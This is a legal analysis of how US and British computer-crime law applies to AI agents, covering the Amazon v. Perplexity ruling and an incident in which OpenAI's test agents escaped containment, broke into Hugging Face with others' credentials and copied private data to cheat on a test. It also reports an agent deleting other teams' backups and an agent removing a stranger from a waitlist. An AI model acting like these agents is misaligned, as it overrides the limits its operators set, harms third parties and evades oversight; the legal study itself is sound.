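The agent sent the commands, but it isn't a person, so it can't be the offender. The engineer knowingly sent a command, the request to update one repository, and that request led to the damage. But the engineer didn't intend any damage, and neither did the administrator who opened all 40 repositories. Unless someone wanted the backups deleted, or at least knew they would be, no one has committed the offence. If the engineer had told the agent to delete a rival team's backups, the engineer would have committed it, even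 though software did the deleting.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

The most important ruling so far on AI agents under the CFAA concerns case 4. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet works much like any other browser, but it has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can carry out tasks such as shopping on Amazon.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how Perplexity's Assistant operates on Amazon's site. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser. Perplexity's servers thus direct the Assistant's actions without contacting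 Amazon's servers.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't want Perplexity's AI products in its store. It later sent a cease-and-desist letter and set up technical blocks, which worked at first. Amazon wanted Comet to use a user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify the visiting software. This would have let Amazon detect and block the Assistant. Perplexity chose not to use one, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

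In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win, though she thought the question was close. In her view, the Assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's authorisation. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that she barred the Assistant from the store and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

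### Why the user did the accessing

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Writing for the court, Judge Milan Smith first examined the statute's words "whoever" and "accesses", which courts had skipped over in most earlier cases.

The panel held that the Assistant itself can't access anything in the legal sense. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The panel cited a definition that lists individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies. That definition comes from the federal firearms chapter, but the general definition for federal statutes is nearly the same, and neither mentions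 software.

The argument that an AI agent is a "person" under the CFAA looks weak. The Act's definition of "person" ends with "legal or other entity", and an AI agent could be an "other entity" in the loosest sense, but everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation.

If the Assistant is a tool, someone else accessed Amazon's computers, but that doesn't settle who. Perplexity is a company, so it counts as a "whoever" under the Act, as does the customer. The panel therefore asked whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers, either directly or by using the Assistant. It found no direct entry, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. It also found no entry through the Assistant. Relying on *Van Buren*, it took access to mean entering a system, and held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions isn't entry. The user had entered Amazon's computers,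 with the Assistant's help.

Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The panel didn't choose between the two comparisons. A better one may be someone who stays at home and tells a shopper over the phone what to pick up. That person influences everything the shopper does but hasn't entered the shop.

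The panel had to consider two earlier cases about Facebook. Amazon relied on one of them, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and its users willingly gave it access to their Facebook pages. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still withdraw Power's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. Power needed permission from both its users and Facebook. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this requirement to AI agents before Amazon's lawsuit.

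The panel pointed out that the *Power Ventures* court had spent nearly all its analysis on authorisation and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. The rule about withdrawing permission therefore applies only after the site has shown that the company accessed its computers. The rule otherwise seems to fit Comet, since Amazon also objected, wrote a letter and was ignored.

*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) helped Perplexity more. It involved a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and a district court held that the extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers. The panel accepted that the Assistant does more than passively collect data, since it also clicks and buys. But in both cases the developer's own servers did not contact the site, which Ropes & Gray considers the decisive fact.

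The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was also concerned that if Perplexity were the intruder, shoppers who asked for its help might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, and it thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed too. That law defines access more broadly and covers anyone who causes it, but the panel again thought the user was the one accessing Amazon or causing the access.

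### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling is narrow. It came early in the case and addressed whether Amazon was likely to win, and the lawsuit continues in the district court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had shown enough loss. The panel also left open whether tort law could make Perplexity liable for the Assistant's actions. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

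The panel also left open whether, on different facts, a developer might control its agent in such a way that the developer itself gains entry to a site. This is the most important question for other agents.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, according to Yona of the legal site FindLaw. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision therefore binds federal trial courts in the western states, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

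### When no user directs the agent

The panel could name the user as the accessor because a user was sitting at the computer that made the contact. In Case 3, no customer had sent OpenAI's agents when they entered Hugging Face, and the agents were running on OpenAI's infrastructure rather than a user's computer.

Most of the elements are easier to meet on those facts than they were against Perplexity. OpenAI is a company, so it can be a "whoever". The agents got through closed gates and copied private data, so they obtained information. They used real users' credentials, but those users had never lent them to OpenAI, and Hugging Face had never agreed to let OpenAI in. Read very literally, "can or cannot access" might mean that the gate was up because the agents had working credentials. But then anybody with a stolen password would have authorisation, and the "without authorization" clause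 would no longer cover the outside hackers it is aimed at.

It is less certain whether the access counts as OpenAI's. The natural argument is that an agent that is a tool must be somebody's tool, and OpenAI is the only candidate. The panel sided with Perplexity mainly because there was no direct contact, but that reasoning wouldn't help OpenAI much. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may decide differently when an agent contacts a third party's servers directly, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and third-party sites.

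OpenAI could answer that nobody used the tool to enter Hugging Face, because nobody sent it there. The panel's reserved question, about a developer that controls its agent so as to gain entry, gives this answer some support. But if a developer accesses a system only when it controls the agent that enters, a developer that has lost control of its agents would, perversely, be better placed than one that steers them carefully. A court could avoid this result by holding that a company accesses whatever its own machines enter. It could then leave the remaining questions to the second element, since OpenAI may have accessed Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

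Internet Cases, a law blog, compares this problem to a similar one in copyright law. In the *Aereo* case, the Supreme Court treated a streaming company as the one performing television broadcasts, although customers pressed the buttons. According to the blog, this was because Aereo had built its whole system to produce that result. In the older *Netcom* case, an online service made copies only as a side effect of running its servers, which counted in its favour. OpenAI's test falls somewhere between the two cases, because it was built to make agents attack computers, but not the one at issue.

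Many commercial agents also fall between the cases of Comet and the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works for a user but browses from a virtual computer that OpenAI runs. If a customer asked Comet and ChatGPT agent to buy the same book from the same shop, the law might treat only one of the two developers as an intruder, solely because the browsers ran in different places.

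### Whose errand is it?

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary published by Harvard's technology law journal, starts from that problem. Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent is working for instead of where it runs. If an agent is carrying out a task that its user assigned, courts would presume that the developer shares the user's right of access. The site's owner could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the developer's own ends. For example, if a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle and the developer uses the login to copy prices for a rival shop, the developer could not rely on the customer's right of access.

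The argument is based partly on agency law, under which an account holder can authorise someone else to act on the account, but only for a particular task. Wu adds that customers who may enter a site shouldn't lose that right by choosing the wrong software. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of a support company that used automated tools to download files its clients were entitled to. Oracle's terms prohibited the method, but the court held that using a prohibited method didn't violate California's computer crime law when the taking itself was permitted. People also need fair warning of what is a crime, and a customer can't see which machine an agent runs on.

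On this view, Amazon's technical blocks weren't a gate in the *Van Buren* sense, because they detected the Assistant regardless of whether the customer's password was valid. Wu calls such a block a term of service "dressed in code". Amazon could enforce its actual terms by closing the accounts of customers who use the Assistant, and Wu finds no sign in the record that it has done so. Amazon also runs its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

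Site owners have a good reply in Amazon's petition for a rehearing, which gave the example of a customer who types "order paper towels" without mentioning Amazon. Perplexity's software picks the shop, submits the saved password and clicks through to the checkout, so it is odd to say that the customer, rather than the software, accessed the site. Amazon also argued that the ruling weakens owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade body for publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

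Wu could answer that choosing a shop is part of the errand, as it would be for a human assistant sent out for paper towels. That would explain the customer's authority, but not why the shop has to let the assistant in. A shop can refuse a customer's assistant while still serving the customer, and *Power Ventures* seems to give websites the same right. Wu also concedes that the site never receives the user's instructions. Its owner can study the agent's requests, but may have to sue before finding out who the agent was acting for.

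Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees no easy answer because owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more than they need.

Wu's test has a gap for the agents that cause the most trouble, because it assumes that an agent serves either its user or its developer. A misaligned agent may do something neither of them wanted. The gym agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list was, in a way, working for Andrew, and nothing suggests that its developers gained from the removal. The presumption wouldn't excuse the removal, because Andrew could only pass on rights he had himself. If the agent had cancelled Andrew's own booking by mistake, the gym would have no complaint under Wu's test, and Andrew would have to complain to whoever supplied the agent. The presumption doesn't apply in case 3, because there is no user whose authorisation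 the developer could inherit.

The table shows how the access and authorisation elements apply to the four cases if no human asked for the conduct that caused the complaint. The exception is case 4, where the user asked the agent to shop.

| Case | Who accesses the computer? | Is the access unauthorised? | Where that leaves the access offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: within permission, against the operator's intent | The operator, on its own system | No. The gate was open, and purpose doesn't matter after *Van Buren* | Not met. The damage offence could apply to a person who intended the damage |
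| 2: beyond permission, operator's own systems | The operator, on its own system | A closed gate was passed, but the operator can't trespass on its own computer | Probably not met |
| 3: into a third party's system | Most plausibly the operator, whose machines made the contact; no court has decided | Yes, if the agent passed a login or similar barrier; no, if it only read public pages, as in *hiQ* | Both elements probably met behind a barrier, but intention is still missing |
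| 4: user agrees, site owner objects | The user, if the agent works as Comet does; open if the developer's servers contact the site | The user has authorisation. Under *Power Ventures* a site can withdraw a separate company's, but the *Perplexity* panel didn't reach this | Not met by a developer like Perplexity; open for agents that run on the developer's servers |

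## Finding a person with the intent that US criminal law requires

A prosecutor could probably prove that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers without authorisation. But the CFAA's access offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the *Perplexity* panel held that only a person can do that. ZwillGen takes the ruling to mean that an AI agent can't have the intent the Act requires. The prosecutor would therefore have to find a human who meant to get in, or a company that acted through such a person.

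In 1986, Congress changed the intent required for the access offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally". According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), senators wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access because they worried that "knowingly" might cover somebody who had stumbled into another person's files.

### What prosecutors must prove about awareness

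Federal prosecutors follow a charging policy, the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, which the department last updated in May 2022. They may charge someone with access "without authorization" only if three conditions hold:

- Nobody with the power to authorise the access had done so under any circumstances.
- The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.
- Prosecution would serve the department's goals, which are to promote privacy and cybersecurity.

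The defendant must have known those facts at the time, so finding out a week later isn't enough. They don't need to have known the law, so a man who logs in with a stolen password can't defend himself by claiming he thought that was legal.

Under the policy, evidence of the defendant's awareness can include a technical barrier put up by the owner (even one that failed), a clear warning to keep out, or the defendant's own words or behaviour. In case 4, a clear cease-and-desist letter can be enough, because the department treats people who receive and understand one as unauthorised from then on.

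In case 1, the policy nearly rules out an access charge. Prosecutors can charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration completely closes off an area to them, but the maintenance agent's account could open all 40 repositories.

Some of the best evidence of awareness in case 3 is that one of OpenAI's agents wrote, before the break-in, that Hugging Face was out of bounds. If an employee had written this before breaking in, it would be very strong evidence of that employee's awareness. But nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI read the agent's statement before the attack was over.

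The policy binds only prosecutors, and the department could rewrite it, but the statute would still contain the word "intentionally". Courts have rarely applied that word to accidental access. Orin Kerr, a law professor, observed in 2003 that defendants had disputed the mental element only under statutes that also required damage. Those defendants admitted knowingly entering without authorisation but disputed whether they had meant to do harm.

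### The engineer and the managers

The engineer who started the test run intended an attack, but only on practice targets. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a person who shoots at one man and kills another is still a murderer. That doctrine doesn't apply here because it transfers only guilty intent, and attacking a practice target on your employer's machines is lawful.

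The engineer would face more legal risk if the instructions had been looser. In its prompts to the agents in the July incidents, OpenAI named one route and warned that others would fail. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, describes those prompts unfairly when it claims that the agents were doing what they had been asked to do, which was to reach a goal "by any means necessary".

The on-call staff who let the run continue after the June alert were dealing with a break-in on OpenAI's own systems, about two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Whoever allowed testing to resume on July 7 had a stronger warning, but still only about what agents might do. Nobody has shown that this person wanted the agents to enter another company's systems.

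The managers who approved a test without the usual safeguards are easier to blame. Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains how recklessness could support a criminal charge. One of the CFAA's damage offences, § 1030(a)(5)(B), requires only recklessness, so a prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to give a highly capable model a hacking task with its safeguards off and a route to the internet.

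The theory has a serious problem because the offence requires intentional access. The statute, as published on GovInfo, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a manager who carelessly let the agents out hasn't met the access requirement, however much damage followed.

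It is also debatable whether the managers were reckless. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, a July commentary on the legal news site Above the Law, compares the test to a crash test in which engineers remove a car's brakes on purpose. It points out that AI companies routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and that OpenAI meant to keep the agents contained. This defence was reasonable in July, but it is weaker now that OpenAI has disclosed the June alert, because managers who learn that agents escaped containment in one test are expected to fix the containment before the next.

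Managers could also cite the charging policy's exception for good-faith security research, under which prosecutors should decline a case if the defendant intended to do such research and the conduct consisted of it. The research must be solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and the researcher must design it to avoid harm. The exception fits the staff's aims fairly well, although they were measuring models rather than fixing software. But it doesn't fit what the agents did at Hugging Face, where they copied private data to cheat on a test.

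### How a company acquires intent

A company has no mind, so US federal law attributes its employees' intent to it. If an employee commits a crime within the scope of their job, and at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty too. The Supreme Court accepted this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which a railroad's managers had paid illegal rebates to a customer. The company can be guilty even if its rules forbade the conduct.

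Suppose a sales manager uses a stolen password to copy a rival's price list. Both the manager's access and the manager's intent count as the company's. If an AI sales agent does the same thing without anyone asking it to, a court might still attribute the access to the company because the company's machines made the contact, but there is no employee whose intent the court can attribute to the company.

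In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, so the term "AI agent" can mislead. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary that US courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The law therefore doesn't recognize intent in an AI agent, although it can hold an employer responsible for a human agent's intent.

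Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue, in a paper mentioned by Above the Law, that courts should judge legal intent by how something functions, not by whether it has a mind. By that standard, the agents meant to enter Hugging Face. A court that agreed would still need a new rule to attribute a nonperson's intent to a company.

A prosecutor could instead try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court let the jury add together the knowledge of several employees. At OpenAI, some staff knew about the June break-in, others knew that Artifactory had a connection to the internet, and others knew that the safeguards were off. Together, these facts could show that the company knew of a risk. But OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, a week after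 it ended, so no employee knew of the actual access while it was happening. Intent is even harder to establish this way, because combining what several employees knew doesn't show that any of them wanted to break in.

### What Robert Morris intended

Security technologist Bruce Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he asked how the attack was different from the Morris Worm, which "was also an experiment that escaped the lab."

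Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student at Cornell in 1988. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how poor network security was. The worm could get into a computer through bugs in a mail program or a program that looked up users, through trusted connections between machines, or by guessing passwords.

Morris didn't want the worm to crash anything, since that would draw attention to it. He programmed it to check whether each computer already had a copy, and to copy itself if the result was negative. But administrators could protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh positive. A machine that gave 70 positive results would end up with ten extra copies. Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would run this check.

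Morris released the worm on November 2, 1988, from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. He and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

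The law at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused damage or blocked their use, with losses of at least $1,000. A jury convicted Morris, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, and that he had never meant to cause damage.

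The Second Circuit disagreed and held that the government had to prove only that Morris intended the access. It relied mainly on how Congress had edited the statute. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access only. Morris had some support from a House report that called the offence "malicious damage", but the court gave more weight to the wording and to the senators' concern about people who enter a system by accident.

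Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, because he had exploited a hole in the mail program rather than using it to send mail, and the worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

Morris released his experimental worm intending it to enter other people's computers, and only the extent of the damage was accidental. OpenAI meant to contain its agents, so their escape was accidental. Morris's case would be much closer to OpenAI's if he had been testing the worm on a closed network and it had escaped by itself. The senators' concern about inadvertent access would then have helped him.

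Under *Morris*, a developer that deliberately released an agent to break into whatever it could find couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent picked the victims. Morris didn't choose which computers his worm entered or direct it after its release, and he was still guilty. Cohen and colleagues use *Morris* to support a case against a developer whose agents escaped, but the ruling doesn't extend to that situation. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed after a remote software update damaged a car. As in *Morris*, the access in that case was intentional, and the defendant could claim only that the damage wasn't.

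Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but the two lesser ones still follow the distinction recognised in *Morris*, requiring intentional access but not intentional damage.

### Do repeated incidents amount to knowledge?

Experts disagree about how far the Act reaches. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the OpenAI incidents, the report would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him and two lawyers who reach different conclusions.

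Ohm's test shows that the conduct was serious enough to be criminal, but not that a crime took place, because putting an employee in the AI system's place supplies the missing intent. An employee has a mind that can hold the intent and a legal status that lets the law attribute that intent to the company. Ohm seems aware of this. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he also said autonomous systems fit poorly under statutes that depend on human intent, and that he would prefer a clearer law.

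Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Bailey helped develop the department's policy on good-faith research, so he has a good sense of what its prosecutors look for.

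Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks past incidents could establish the required intent. The first company whose agents broke out could say it hadn't known they could. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argues, another one is "at a minimum knowing".

There is some evidence that OpenAI had earlier warnings. In its civil complaint, described by Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It also lists earlier cases, including ones at the Wikimedia Foundation and the software repository RubyGems. In a letter reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". None of this establishes which incidents the people running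 the July test knew about. A company may also discover an old incident only when it searches its records after a new one.

Foreseeing a risk usually doesn't count as knowledge, even for someone fully aware of the earlier incidents. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that US courts and legislatures often borrow from, a person causes a result knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow from what they do, and recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.

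If each test has a 2% chance of ending in a break-in, the company expects nothing to go wrong in any one test, so it is at most reckless. But if it runs 200 such tests and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 98%. Kajunju's argument is more attractive when applied to the whole programme, because the company can then be nearly sure that a break-in will happen. However, criminal law doesn't normally count this as knowledge. A firm that builds hundreds of skyscrapers can be nearly sure that a worker will die on one of them, but nobody would say that it knowingly killed the worker.

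Kajunju's case would be strongest if a company repeated a failed test without changing anything. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Anyone who ran the same agents again on the same tasks, with the same escape route open, could expect another break-in. The access offence requires intent, not just knowledge, but judges sometimes treat knowing that a result is practically certain as equivalent to intending it. If the company had closed the known escape routes first, it would have foreseen only a risk of another break-in.

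Alston & Bird's legal advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a company can count as knowing a fact that it deliberately avoided confirming. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe the fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and said that recklessness is not enough. Poor monitoring therefore doesn't qualify, but switching off logs because of what they might show could.

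That makes Blumenthal's other accusations important for future cases. In the official copy of his September 9 letter, he cites reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of the failures and made its newest model harder to audit (Blumenthal, 2026). If a prosecutor could prove that somebody limited auditing to avoid learning about break-ins, the company would find it harder to plead ignorance of the next one. The accusations alone don't prove that motive.

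### When someone sets an agent on a target

Intent is much easier to prove when a person wants the break-in. A thief who sends an AI agent to steal a company's records has the required intent even without understanding how the agent got in, just as Morris didn't need to know which of his four methods had worked on a given machine. A general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), also treats anyone who wilfully causes another to carry out a criminal act as if they had done it themselves.

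In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Alston & Bird notes that the order doesn't widen the Act. The order should lead to more cases against such people, but prosecutors must still prove intent, even when nobody wanted the break-in.

Intent is less clear when instructions are vague. A salesman might tell a capable agent to get a rival's customer list and not ask how. Alston & Bird expects courts to consider whether a break-in was a foreseeable result of the request. That probably favors prosecutors too much, since people foresee many things they don't intend. Better evidence would be that the salesman knew that the list was behind a password and that the agent had no lawful way to get it, because he would then effectively be asking for a break-in.

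In the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to a tiger's owner who leaves its cage unlocked. He says the owner is responsible because they knew what the tiger could do. This is a good argument for making the owner pay for the harm, but the CFAA's access offence requires intentional unauthorised access, and knowing that a system could break in doesn't by itself establish that intent.

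### Whether anyone has been charged

No prosecutor appears to have brought criminal charges over the Hugging Face intrusion as of early December 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported in mid-October that no charges had been brought, and none have been announced since. A grand jury can work in secret, so there could still be an investigation.

Federal officials have shown little sign of wanting a test case. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI had that intention. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly, saying that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make operators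 and developers of agents criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

State authorities have been more active, though not in the criminal courts. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's justice department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California sued two weeks later, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. California can win on both claims without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face.

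## Applying British, European and treaty law on computer misuse

If an agent running in California breaks into a server in London, British law may apply. Britain's counterpart to the CFAA is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. British courts can try its main offences if either the defendant or the target computer was in the country at the time. A London developer whose agents broke into computers abroad could therefore also face prosecution in Britain.

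### What the Computer Misuse Act requires

Section 1 is the basic hacking offence and carries up to two years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. The defendant caused a computer to perform a function.
2. The defendant did so intending to secure access to a program or data held in any computer.
3. The intended access was unauthorised.
4. The defendant knew that at the time.

The first element is much easier to prove than "accesses" in the CFAA. According to *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, the computer can be the defendant's own. The question of who had entered Amazon's computers, which decided *Perplexity*, would therefore matter less in Britain. Perplexity's servers perform a function each time they send the Assistant an instruction, and the aim is to get data from Amazon's site.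 Scotland's version of section 1 is wider still because it also covers someone who intends to enable access.

The dispute in case 4 would then be about authorisation. Under section 17(5), access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. Amazon would say that it controls access to its own servers, and Perplexity would say that customers control access to their own accounts. After Amazon's letter, Perplexity would find it hard to claim it didn't know Amazon objected. But if Perplexity honestly believed that the customer's consent was enough, it might still not have known that the access was unauthorised.

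In the Hugging Face intrusion, the engineer who started OpenAI's test run caused computers to perform functions, but intended access only to practice targets that OpenAI was entitled to attack, so the third element isn't met. Under section 1, the intent needn't be directed at any particular computer. That would cover someone who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find, as Morris did with his worm, but not someone whose agent leaves the target it was given. According to the CPS, recklessness about authorisation isn't enough.

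Section 3 punishes a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, and who either intends to impair the computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. Hindering access to data, even temporarily, also counts. The maximum sentence is ten years.

Under section 3(5), doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", and section 17(8) applies the test of authorisation to whoever does or causes the act. This wording suits crimes committed through software. For example, an outsider who hides an instruction in an email so that a company's AI agent deletes the company's files has caused the deletion and knows that the company never agreed to it.

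The wording helps much less when an agent misbehaves on its own. A court might accept that the engineer who set the six o'clock deadline caused the maintenance agent to delete the backups, but the engineer didn't know that anything unauthorised would happen. Recklessness in section 3 applies only to the damage, so someone who carelessly risks an unauthorised act hasn't committed the offence. The CFAA's reckless damage offence has a similar limit.

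The operator must know that the act was unauthorised even when the harm is very serious. Section 3ZA covers acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life in the worst cases. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, its operator would be guilty under this section only if the operator had known that the act was unauthorised.

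### Employees who misuse their access

Two British cases from the 1990s deal with people who already had some access. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell* (1997), two police officers had private reasons for wanting to know who owned two cars. They asked a computer operator to search the Police National Computer and misled him about why. The Divisional Court held that they hadn't committed the section 1 offence. It thought that the Act was aimed at people who break into computers, and that someone with general authority to use a computer doesn't commit the offence by using it for the wrong purpose.

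The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected much of that reasoning in *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Government of the United States* (1999), usually known as *Allison*. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida could open customers' accounts that she had no instructions to work on. She did so and passed the details to accomplices, who forged credit cards. The United States asked Britain to extradite Allison, an alleged accomplice, so the British courts had to decide whether the analyst's access was unauthorised under the British Act.

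The lower courts followed *Bignell* and held that the access wasn't unauthorised. The House of Lords disagreed. According to *RE Allison* (1999), a law report from the Society for Computers and Law, the Lords held that authority to see one piece of data doesn't extend to other data "of the same kind". A court has to ask whether the person had authority to access the specific data they opened.

The Lords still thought the result in *Bignell* could be right, because the operator had stayed within his own authority by answering a request made in the proper form. That explanation may not apply if an AI agent replaces the operator. An officer who types a false reason into an agent causes a computer to perform a function, with no other person in between. If the police force had clearly limited searches to police work, the officer would probably be guilty.

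The CPS reads *Allison* as meaning that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of their authority. It tells prosecutors to check the employment contract, any spoken advice and the normal practice of the office.

British law is stricter than US law for a human in case 1. The analyst's login gave her access to the accounts she misused, so under *Van Buren* that access was probably authorised. The British Act also defines access to include erasing data, so an employee who deleted other teams' backups, knowing that the company had forbidden it, could be guilty under section 1 as well as section 3. In the United States, only the damage offence would apply.

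The two countries reach the same result for the maintenance agent, because the British Act also punishes only a person and nobody at the company knew what the agent would do. The difference would matter if an engineer had told the agent to delete a rival team's backups despite a written rule against it, because in Britain that rule would be important evidence for the prosecution.

### Is there a gap for reckless release?

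*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), published by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, considers whether Britain could prosecute a similar intrusion. It points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend unauthorised access, and that nobody seems to have done so. If the complaint is that a company was careless in designing, containing or deploying a system, the Act may not cover it. The firm sees a potential gap in the law over whether it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm".

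The rest of the Act supports this reading. Besides section 3, the provision most likely to fill the gap is section 3A, which covers people who make or supply tools for hacking. An AI agent could be such a tool, because the Act's definition of an "article" includes any program. But suppliers are guilty only if they intend somebody to commit an offence with it or believe that this is likely, and the CPS says suspicion isn't enough. The CPS also asks whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses, which favours the developer of a general-purpose agent. And if an agent breaks into a computer without any human wanting it to, there may be no offence for the supplier to have assisted.

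A new offence would also need careful wording. One limited to reckless release might miss the July intrusion, because OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

Mishcon de Reya also warns that companies defending themselves could break the law if they access other people's systems. Section 1 makes no exception for a good motive. A victim that sent its own agent into the attacker's server would intend the access and know it was unauthorised, so the victim would be easier to convict than the developer whose agent carried out the original attack.

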